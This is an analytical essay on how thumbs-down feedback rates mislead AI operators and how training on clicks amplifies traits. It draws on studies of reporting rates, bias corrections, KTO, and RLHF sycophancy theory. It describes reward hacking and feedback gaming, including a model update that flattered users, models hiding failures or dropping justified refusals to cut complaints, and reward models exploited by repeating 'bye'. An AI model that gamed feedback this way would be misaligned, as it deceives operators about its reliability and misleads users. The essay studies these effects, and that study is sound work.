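# How AI systems and their operators game thumbs-down feedback

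## Thumbs-down feedback and why its rate can mislead

Thumbs-down feedback is a rating that users of an AI system give by pressing a button under a response they think is bad. Many chatbots have this button, usually beside a thumbs-up. Operators, the companies or teams that run AI systems and report their metrics, calculate the thumbs-down rate by dividing the number of clicks by the number of responses or sessions. The rate takes almost no effort to collect, comes from real use rather than a test set, and looks like a direct measure of how often the system fails.

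The thumbs-down rate can fall even when the system fails as often as before, or more often. A newly trained model may produce failures that are harder to spot, or an operator may change who sees the button or which sessions count. Any of this can happen unintentionally, though it is sometimes deliberate.

### One click and its three uses

According to Microsoft's published documentation, when someone using its AI assistant Copilot in an office app presses thumbs-down under a response, a pane opens with a question about what went wrong. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for companies to build their own AI agents, has the same buttons. They have been generally available there since June 2025 and are on by default. Microsoft says they are meant to help understand user satisfaction and find things to improve.

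The simplest way for an operator to use thumbs clicks is to show them on a dashboard. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* describes a chart in the Copilot Studio dashboard that shows how many times users pressed each thumb and how the counts change over time. Staff with the right permission can also open individual responses and read the comments. In March 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a "satisfaction rate" for the Microsoft 365 Copilot dashboard. It combines all thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the past 28 days, and managers can filter it by organisation or job function. These features are sensible, and a comment on a specific bad response is among the most useful kinds of feedback. A single percentage is more dangerous because it makes it easy for people who have never read the comments to compare this month with last month.

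Clicks also influence which models are released to the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Once a candidate model looked good on internal evaluations and safety checks, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two or more versions and compares the results. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two side-by-side responses users preferred, and usage patterns. It kept monitoring user feedback after launch.

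Developers can also use clicks in training. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the developer gives the model being trained (the policy) a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Users have usually never seen the responses written during training, so those responses have no clicks. Developers commonly solve this by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict ratings, and using its predictions as the reward. In the same account, OpenAI confirms that its GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, but doesn't explain how it turned clicks into a reward. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users.

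OpenAI defends thumbs-down feedback by saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which is very likely true. But anyone who reads a falling thumbs-down rate as good news assumes that nothing went wrong when users didn't give a thumbs-down, and this is much less plausible.

Sometimes one signal is used for several of these purposes at once. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a support bot that ends by asking users whether it has solved their problem. They can answer yes, answer no or ignore the question, so the signal is a short survey rather than a thumbs-down button. The product team averages the answers into a "Problem Resolution Rate", its most important performance indicator, so the developers also made the answers the bot's main reward. The bot therefore learned to raise the number the team judged it by. The team also monitored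 how often users asked for a human agent, which tracks the real cost of running a call centre. It didn't train the bot to optimise this signal, which gave it something to compare the resolution rate with.

A thumbs-down click is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. When an operator compiles the clicks into a rate and uses it to measure how well the system works, the rate is also an outcome metric, a number computed from what happened in real use. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In machine learning, the resulting behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the reward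 in ways that do not serve its purpose. It is called feedback gaming when the reward comes from people's ratings or reactions.

### From a failure to a click

A failure shows up in the thumbs-down rate only if the system attempted the task, the user noticed the failure and bothered to press the button, and the operator included the session in the count. The rate also includes clicks from users whose answer was fine, but who disliked its tone or didn't want to hear what it said.

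For the sessions in the count, this gives a short formula. Let *f* be the share of attempts that fail, *n* the share of failures that users notice, *r* the share of noticed failures that they report, and *c* the share of successful attempts that draw a complaint anyway. Then:

thumbs-down rate = *f* × *n* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *c*

The product *n* × *r* is the reporting propensity, the probability that a user who encounters a failure reports it. Reliability improves only when *f* falls. A fall in any of the other terms also lowers the thumbs-down rate, even if reliability has not improved.

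An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 10,000 sessions, 1,000 fail, and users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the failures and 0.2% of the successes. After the developer updates the model, 1,200 of 10,000 sessions fail, but the failures are better hidden, and users give a thumbs-down to only 2.5% of them.

| Invented example | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
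| Failures | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Reporting propensity | 5% | 2.5% |
| Clicks on failures | 50 | 30 |
| Clicks on successes (0.2%) | 18 | about 18 |
| All thumbs-down clicks | 68 | about 48 |
| Thumbs-down rate | 0.68% | 0.48% |

The thumbs-down rate has fallen by about 30%, and failures have risen by 20%. (With so few clicks, chance alone could account for a good part of such a drop. A large service has far more clicks and can't blame chance.)

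Someone who sees only the 48 clicks can't tell how many failures occurred. If the reporting propensity had stayed at 5%, 48 clicks would have meant about 575 failures, but the true number in the example is more than twice that. A much smaller drop in propensity can also mislead. With 1,200 failures, the count stays at or below the old 68 as long as users report no more than 4.2% of them, so a drop from 5% to 4.2% is enough to hide a 20% rise in failures. Complaints about good answers make up 18 of the original 68 clicks, and a model that adopted a friendlier tone could eliminate many of them without fixing a single failure.

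How far *n* can move depends on what kind of failure users meet. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analysed a public chatbot whose users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of its messages and stated their reasons. Nonsensical responses accounted for 1.04 percentage points and off-topic ones for 0.85, together about 86% of the total. Users can spot both faults without checking anything. Current chatbots produce much less obvious nonsense than those of that generation, so the mix today is presumably different. A wrong figure in a plausible answer is harder to spot, because the user has to know the right figure or look it up.

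The formula leaves out whether the system attempts a task and whether the operator counts it, because those steps determine which sessions the formula applies to. They can still change the rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original 10,000 sessions consisted of 8,000 easy tasks, of which 5% fail, and 2,000 hard ones, of which 30% fail. That makes 1,000 failures, as before. Now the system declines half of the hard tasks, and the operator leaves those sessions out of the count. There are 700 failures in 9,000 sessions, so *f* drops from 10% to 7.8% and the thumbs-down rate drops from 0.68% to 0.57%. Yet the system is no better at any task, and it would have handled 700 of the 1,000 declined requests correctly. A fall in the failure rate therefore counts as an improvement only if the mix of tasks is the same before and after.

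Even a perfect count of failures would leave out much of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the concept from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide it into four parts: how consistently a system behaves across repeated runs, how well it withstands changed conditions, how predictable its failures are, and how bad their consequences are. Two agents can fail equally often while one fails only on a known type of task and the other fails at random. An average success rate also counts a formatting error the same as a deleted file. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A thumbs-down rate leaves out the same information as an average success rate, and it also depends on users' attention.

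### Noise, training and operators

A thumbs-down rate can mislead because the signal was always noisy, because training distorted it, or because the operator distorted it. People often call all three Goodhart's law, but they call for different responses.

Noise is the mildest of the three. Users press the wrong button, are in a bad mood, or misjudge the answer, and most never press anything. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects, in which "regressional" describes cases where the proxy and the goal don't match perfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the method beats picking at random, but some of the tallest candidates will be poor players. The remedy is to discount the score for its known unreliability,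 so the paper describes this as the easiest form to beat.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes a measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds. Similarly, a low reporting propensity does little harm as long as it is stable. If users in the invented example had kept reporting 5% of failures after the update, the 1,200 failures would have produced about 78 clicks instead of 68. The operator would have seen only a small fraction of the failures but would still have known that things had got worse.

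Training can break that stability, because it changes the responses that users react to. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "extremal" for cases in which optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the proxy and the goal went together. In the model with *M* and *G*, the danger comes from discrepancies with thick tails, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives a strong form of the law for a discrepancy that follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has. Among the top values of *M*, a higher measure then goes with a *lower* value of the goal. This is a theorem about a very simple model and involves no data on thumbs, but user ratings could plausibly have thick-tailed errors too. A confident, invented answer that no user can check might score very well and be worthless. An ordinary model may rarely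 write one, but training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so such answers can become common.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses two further routes. In the causal route, long answers may tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then come to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial route, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The paper describes its 2022 models as too weak for such strategies, so this was not expected in its experiments, but it calls it entirely plausible that later systems would be capable of them.

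Operators can distort the thumbs-down rate without changing the model. Anyone who builds an agent in Copilot Studio can turn off the reaction buttons, and Microsoft notes that agents published to the Microsoft 365 Copilot channel don't support reactions. Moving users to that channel would remove both their positive and negative reactions from the data. There are ordinary reasons for such choices, including privacy, and the option to turn off reactions isn't evidence that anyone uses it to make the rate look better.

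Counting rules can have a similar effect on implicit feedback, which is satisfaction inferred from behaviour. Copilot Studio's generative mode counts a session as "Resolved implied" if it times out while the agent isn't waiting for the user's input. This includes sessions in which the user got what they needed and left, as well as those in which the user got a wrong answer and gave up. The detailed view separates "Resolved implied" sessions from those in which the user confirmed success, but the headline category "Resolved" includes both.

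More data reduces noise, since random errors average out over many clicks, but it doesn't correct a signal that training has distorted. If users can't see the failures, a million clicks will miss the same failures as a thousand. If the operator has changed the interface or the counting rule, the figures from before and after the change are not comparable. In the invented update, reporting propensity might have halved because the new model's errors were harder to spot, or because the operator had moved the button into a menu. The dashboard would have shown 48 clicks in both cases.

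## Who presses thumbs-down and what goes unreported

Even when nobody trains on the clicks or moves the button, the thumbs-down rate comes from a small and unusual group of users. Most people who get a bad answer don't click anything; they ask again, put up with it or leave.

### How rarely people click

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese AI assistant. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times, which is 0.16% of sessions. They complained in words 199 times, about three times as often, and they also rephrased requests 4,773 times and repeated them 10,337 times. To find repeats, software flagged messages that closely resembled the previous one and a language model checked the matches. The resulting count probably overstates the number of failures, because someone who asks for a second poem may have liked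 the first. The users had also volunteered to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

Clicks were rare among professionals too. Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025). The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also had a language model judge the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, and it classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model's label was right for 85% of the negative messages.

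Users of Meta's public research chatbot clicked the feedback buttons far more often. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users of the larger version liked 4% of its messages and disliked about 3%. In the later and larger dataset behind *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who try a research demo probably expect to give feedback, whereas developers with a bug to fix don't. Comparing the thumbs-down rates of two products is therefore a poor way to judge which one is better.

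A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a better signal either. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes a competition for conversational systems in which users could score the whole conversation. The thesis reports only that users scored fewer than 50% of conversations, so the share could have been nearly half. The scores didn't correlate with the positive and negative remarks users made during the conversations.

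### Why dissatisfied people stay silent

Marketing researchers studied why dissatisfied customers stay silent long before chatbots existed. In a 1987 article on complaint management, Claes Fornell and Birger Wernerfelt used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" (complaining) and "exit" (leaving). Complaining takes effort, so customers have a reason to do it only if it might achieve something, such as a refund. Fornell and Wernerfelt concluded that, within cost limits, a company should try to get as many complaints as possible from its dissatisfied customers, because keeping a customer often costs less than winning a new one. Managers are therefore wrong to treat a fall in complaints as success.

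Pressing thumbs-down takes less effort than writing a complaint, but it also gets the user less, since it usually brings neither a refund nor a better answer. Rephrasing the question might at least produce a better answer, which fits the counts Hong and colleagues reported.

People who rate a conversation tend to have had a strong reaction to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that raters are self-selected and that very good and very bad interactions may be over-represented. It advises against comparing absolute rates in this data with those in general traffic. It does treat trends over time as informative, which is reasonable only if the same kinds of people keep reporting the same kinds of failures.

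### Missing not at random

Whether someone rates a response depends partly on how good it was, so the ratings users leave can give a skewed picture of quality. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of recording a case depends on the value they want to measure. If a server fault deleted a random tenth of all ratings, by contrast, the rest would still give a fair picture, though a slightly noisier one.

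Some users are also more likely than others to report a bad answer. In this invented example, the system fails equally often for two groups, and nobody presses thumbs-down on a good answer.

| Invented example | Professional users | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures (10%) | 500 | 500 |
| Reporting propensity | 8% | 2% |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 40 | 10 |
| Thumbs-down rate | 0.8% | 0.2% |

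On a dashboard, the system looks four times worse for professionals. An operator who believed this would assign its engineers to the wrong problem. If casual users grew to 8,000 of the 10,000 sessions, total clicks would fall 36%, from 50 to 32, even though 10% of sessions would still fail.

An operator who records each user's group can avoid this mistake by looking at the groups separately. But much of what leads people to report a failure, such as knowing enough about the subject to notice it, isn't in the logs.

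### Correcting for who reports

In May 2026 two researchers at Cisco proposed a statistical correction. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, use thumbs-up and thumbs-down together to estimate what share of all responses is good. They start from post-stratification, an established technique in survey research, which works like this:

1. Sort all interactions by topic, including those that nobody rated. (Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then groups prompts with similar numbers.)
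2. Within each topic, calculate the share of ratings that are positive.
3. Multiply that share by the topic's share of *all* interactions, not its share of ratings.
4. Add up the results.

Suppose a chatbot handles 9,000 writing requests, of which 90% go well, and 1,000 coding requests, of which 50% go well. Users rate 1% of the writing responses and 20% of the coding responses. That makes 90 ratings for writing, 81 of them positive, and 200 for coding, 100 of them positive. Pooling them gives 181 out of 290, or 62%. Post-stratification, which weights each category by its share of requests, gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, the true success rate.

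It's correct because, in this example, users within each topic are equally likely to rate good and bad responses. In practice, unhappy users are often more likely to click, and sorting by topic doesn't fix that. For each topic, the operator sees the thumbs-up count *U* and the thumbs-down count *D*. These depend on the share of good responses *q*, which the operator wants to know, but also on how often users rate good responses and how often they rate bad ones. With two equations and three unknowns, the operator can't calculate *q* from the counts alone.

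If *k* is how many times likelier users are to rate a bad response than a good one, and every click is honest, the equations can be rearranged to

*q* = *kU* / (*kU* + *D*)

With 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, *q* is 50% if *k* is 2 and 80% if *k* is 8. Both pairs of values fit the clicks perfectly, so choosing between them requires outside information about *k*.

Morandi and Viswanathan supply that information with priors, ranges of values that an analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. For their best model, they assume that users rate roughly 7% of good responses and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, with wide margins around both figures. They make no strong assumption about response quality.

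The researchers tested it on simulated clicks. They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10. They counted responses that scored 7 or more as good, which made 62.5% of them good. They dropped the 49% of responses that the software couldn't assign to a topic. For the rest, they simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to give a rating to a bad response as to a good one.

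The plain share of positive ratings was 26%. Sorting by topic alone raised the estimate only to 36%. The model with priors gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeated simulations, the interval from the model with priors always contained the true value, while the topic-only model's interval never did. When the researchers varied the maximum value of *k* from 1 to 30, the error of the model with priors stayed between 4 and 13 percentage points.

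The correction improves the estimate when unhappy users dominate the ratings, but an interval about 40 points wide is too wide to show whether last week's update made things worse. When the simulated users were no more likely to rate bad responses than good ones, the correction made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points compared with 2.5 for the plain share. The simulation was also easier than real use, because users rated 16.7% of responses, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for real deployments, and never clicked the wrong button.

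The source of the priors is also a problem. The researchers suggest that operators set the central value of *k* to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up on their dashboard, which is right if about half of all responses are good. But putting *k* = *D*/*U* into the formula gives *q* = 50% whatever the clicks were, so the central estimate only repeats that assumption. The researchers reply that their margins are wide enough to absorb the error. That may be so, but they are also why the final interval is so wide.

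### Where the 34% and 83% come from

Morandi and Viswanathan illustrate how large the bias can be with a deployed system whose feedback suggested a quality of 34% when its "recovered true quality" was 83%.

The 2026 paper cites as its source Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. This is a defensive publication, a type of document that companies release to stop others from patenting an idea and that doesn't go through scientific peer review. It shares an author with the 2026 paper, and its abstract describes the system but gives neither figure.

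More importantly, the "recovered" 83% is a statistical estimate, not the share of responses that someone checked and found to be good. According to the 2026 paper, the method in the defensive publication is the topic-only model, which missed the true value by 26 points and whose interval never contained it in 50 simulations. Its estimates were too low in those simulations, so the deployed system could even have been better than 83%, but nobody can tell from a number this method produced. The pair of figures illustrates how far a correction can move an estimate, and shouldn't be taken as a measurement of how far user feedback was from the truth.

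### When the propensity changes

A correction relies on assumptions about users' reporting habits, usually based on past behavior. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors carry over to new model versions as long as the feedback interface stays the same, because the priors describe how users behave, not how good the system is. They are right that a redesigned button would require new priors. But how likely users are to report a mistake also depends on the model, because they report only the mistakes they notice, and a new model's mistakes may be easier or harder to notice.

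An operator might correctly work out that its users are four times as likely to rate a response when it is bad as when it is good, and then train a new model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

| Invented example | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Good responses | 80% | 75% |
| Good responses that get a thumbs-up | 1% | 1% |
| Bad responses that get a thumbs-down | 4% | 2% |
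| Thumbs-up clicks | 80 | 75 |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 80 | 50 |
| Estimated quality, with *k* = 4 | 80% | 86% |

The correction is exactly right for the old model, but for the new one it gives an improvement of 6 points when quality has fallen by 5. The true value of *k* is now 2, which would give the right answer of 75%, but the operator can't tell this from the click counts. The operator may trust the result more than a raw thumbs-down rate because a statistician has corrected it for bias.

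Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of interactions that people have independently rated for quality. The comparison would expose the error if the operator drew a new set after each update and the raters were better than users at spotting the model's mistakes.

### Complaints inside the conversation

Users who ignore the button often reveal what they think in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used a language model to look for such feedback, both positive and negative, in two public collections of conversations. It found feedback in 454 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly compare chatbots, and in 485 of 1,000 from WildChat, where users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs.

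To see when this happens, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the two collections. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn on contained feedback.

The researchers count requests for missing information as negative feedback, such as when a user asks the model to label an axis on a plot, so frequent negative feedback doesn't mean that nearly every response failed. Long conversations are also a biased sample, since people who got what they wanted have less reason to continue. At Google, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Implicit feedback covers many users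 who never click, but it has its own selection bias.

Feedback within conversations is also hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in their fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 61% of its flags were correct. Their larger analyses use this detector, so those results are less certain than the hand-labelled ones.

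They then tested whether models could learn from the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses users had complained about, taking the complaints into account, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models on the rewrites. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, when trained on the rewrites and 6.19 when trained on the fresh answers. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, training on the rewrites lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while training on the fresh answers raised it to 28.7.

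A simpler method, closer to training on thumbs ratings, encouraged responses that users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about. With data from either collection, it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. The other model, Mistral-7B, improved on MT-Bench with both collections, but improved substantially on WildBench only with WildChat data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess what users meant but didn't write, which helps with short questions but may make the model follow detailed instructions less closely. They didn't test this explanation directly. The scores may instead have been wrong, because a language model, GPT-4, graded both benchmarks.

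*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment in which models revised responses from real conversations with and without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. The researchers then asked another language model to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. It preferred the revision with the fix in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

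These numbers may be quite unreliable, because a language model also decided whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on responses in which the researchers had planted errors. Complaints helped on those responses too, and the judge chose the correct revision from the larger model only 55% of the time. So complaints probably contain useful information that automatic graders miss. But the experiment only tested revisions of single responses, not whether training on complaints makes a model better overall.

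### Thumbs-down on good answers

Users sometimes press thumbs-down on answers with nothing wrong in them. When crowdworkers reviewed messages that users of *BlenderBot 3* had rated, they disagreed with 21% of the dislikes and 30% of the likes. The crowdworkers hadn't asked the questions and may sometimes have been wrong themselves, but 21% is a lot of disagreement over a signal that people take to mean failure.

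Users often complain about an answer because they wanted something else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should have been vegan. They had a language model classify real complaints by whether they would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% did. The rest could help personalise a chatbot for one user, but they aren't evidence that it fails in general. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer can also frustrate people who don't understand it.

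Justified refusals are the most worrying case because the user's displeasure may mean the system worked. Liu and colleagues found little evidence that refusals explained the negative feedback in their logs. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. The logs come largely from 2023 models, and the analysis covers written complaints, so clicks on today's systems could differ. The researchers also found that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests, and some did so to encourage further harmful answers.

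Refusals can account for a large share of thumbs-downs even when they are rare, because few users press the button at all. Suppose a system rightly refuses 1% of requests and one in ten of those users presses thumbs-down. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the thumbs-down rate. If the total rate is 0.5%, the operator could cut it by a fifth by answering requests that the system should refuse.

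## How training amplifies errors in the feedback

If refusals draw more thumbs-downs than other responses and the developer trains on those ratings, the model will refuse less often, even if nobody decided that it should. The same goes for any trait that affects ratings, such as agreeing with users or hiding a mistake. The change in behaviour can be much larger than the difference in ratings, because training pushes the model towards the responses that score best rather than matching the size of the difference.

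### Two routes from clicks to a trained model

One route is to train a classifier to predict the rating and use its prediction as the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with heart reactions, which are a purely positive signal. They took a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot and labelled each one 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 otherwise. They then trained a language model to predict the label by minimising binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

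loss = −[*l* log *g* + (1 − *l*) log(1 − *g*)]

Here *l* is the label and *g* is the classifier's predicted probability that the label is 1. If the label is 1, the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 90% and 2.3 for a prediction of 10%, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss. Over many similar responses, the average loss is lowest when *g* equals the share labeled 1. The classifier therefore learns how often users react to a kind of response, and it learns about the response's quality only as far as those reactions reflect it.

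Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the data used to train a classifier to predict hearts. In principle this is harmless, since it multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every response and doesn't change their ranking. The labels caused more trouble because users rarely react warmly to a refusal, so the classifier gave some justified refusals low scores, and filtering the data barely helped. Heavy training on the classifier's predictions also produced a model that kept saying "bye" because this raised its score.

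A developer can use the same loss for thumbs-downs by giving a label of 1 to every response that didn't get a thumbs-down. A mistake nobody noticed then gets the same label as a correct answer.

The other route, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization or KTO, needs no separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for responses that each have a single good or bad label. Most earlier methods needed pairs, in which someone had picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. The KTO loss is the average of *λ* − *v* over all labelled responses, where

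*v* = *λ*⁺ × *σ*(*β*(*ρ* − *z*₀)) if the label is good

*v* = *λ*⁻ × *σ*(*β*(*z*₀ − *ρ*)) if the label is bad

The symbols mean the following:

- *ρ* is the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to write the response now than before training. It starts at 0 and turns negative if the response becomes less likely.
- *z*₀ is the model's average drift from its starting point, measured in the same units.
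- *σ* is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- *β* controls how quickly further gains stop counting. The suggested default is 0.1.
- *λ*⁺ and *λ*⁻ are the weights of good and bad labels, both 1 by default. The *λ* in the loss is whichever of the two applies, and only keeps the loss from going below zero.

Training lowers this loss by making liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely, relative to the model's average drift. If training crudely makes every liked response more likely, *z*₀ rises too and the loss doesn't fall. When one label is much more common, the developer can weight the two labels differently. With ten bad labels for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving good labels 10 to 15 times the weight of bad ones.

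In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs pairs of responses. The researchers took KTO's labels from existing datasets of comparisons, not from thumbs clicks, and counted the preferred response as good and the other as bad. Other researchers have since used KTO to study how chatbots learn to target users who are easy to persuade.

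KTO copes fairly well with random mistakes in the labels. When a label clashes strongly with what the model has learned so far, the example has almost no effect on training, so KTO tends to ignore wrong clicks, along with correct ones that are hard to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters contradict each other about two responses, a KTO update with equal weights favours the one the majority prefers. This helps if the minority pressed the wrong button, but not if most users prefer the flattering answer.

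*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with real clicks. If a model writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-ups will be on writing requests and most thumbs-downs on coding requests, so the two sets don't show good and bad answers to the same questions. The paper's method applies cross-entropy directly to the model, using *β* × *ρ* as the score, and gives more weight to thumbs-downs on the kinds of prompts that also get thumbs-ups. It worked on artificial labels, made by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The weighting corrects for which prompts get which label, but not for bad answers that nobody reports.

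### How a small difference becomes a large one

Developers who use a reward model usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that chases reward freely can end up writing gibberish that happens to score well. Training then maximises

average reward − *β* × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is to write a response than the starting model, and average this over the trained model's responses. It is 0 if the two models behave identically. A larger *β* keeps the trained model closer to its starting point.

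This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy gives every response the probability

new probability = old probability × exp(*R*/*β*) / *Z*

where *R* is the reward and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Z* is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels out when one compares two of them. If one response earns *D* more reward than another, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(*D*/*β*).

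Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief half the time, and an agreeing response always earns 0.5 more reward than one that corrects the user. If *β* is 0.25, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25) = *e*² ≈ 7.4. They were 1 to 1 and are now 7.4 to 1, so the model agrees about 88% of the time. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| *β* | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, if 50% before | Agreement, if 10% before |
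|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99% | 94% |

Only the ratio of reward to penalty matters, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving *β*. Whether a bias in the reward is small therefore depends on how hard the developer will train on it. A small KL can also produce a large change in behaviour. Going from 50% to 88% agreement takes a KL of only 0.33, compared with values of up to 10 in the over-optimisation experiments below.

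The reward gap of 0.5 could come from a mild preference. Reward models trained on comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response over another is *σ* of the difference in reward. Under this assumption, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. Training amplifies this preference, so the model ends up giving the agreeing response 88% of the time.

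### The 2026 analysis of sycophancy

Real rewards vary from response to response, so agreement doesn't always earn exactly 0.5 more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result that allows for this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let *T* be 1 if a response has some trait, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Their theorem gives the exact change in how often the trait appears:

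change = Cov(*T*, exp(*R*/*β*)) / *Z*

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together. *Z* is the average of exp(*R*/*β*) across the same responses. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to be higher in responses where exp(*R*/*β*) is higher.

When *R*/*β* is small, a simpler version holds, and it takes three steps to derive:

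1. For small *R*/*β*, exp(*R*/*β*) is close to 1 + *R*/*β*.
2. The new average of *T* is therefore about E[*T*(1 + *R*/*β*)] / E[1 + *R*/*β*], where E means the average across the starting model's responses.
3. To first order, this equals E[*T*] + (E[*TR*] − E[*T*] × E[*R*]) / *β*, and the bracket is the covariance of *T* and *R*.

The trait therefore grows by about Cov(*T*, *R*)/*β*. For a yes-or-no trait with starting frequency *p*, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward between responses with the trait and those without it. In the example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If *β* is 2.5, the approximation gives a rise of 5 percentage points, and the exact rise is also 5.0. If *β* is 0.25, the approximation gives a rise from 50% to 100%, but the trait actually rises to 88%, so the approximation only works for light training.

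Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), if a model almost never agrees with a certain false belief, light training does little to amplify that agreement. The effect is largest when the model is about equally likely to agree with the user or correct them.

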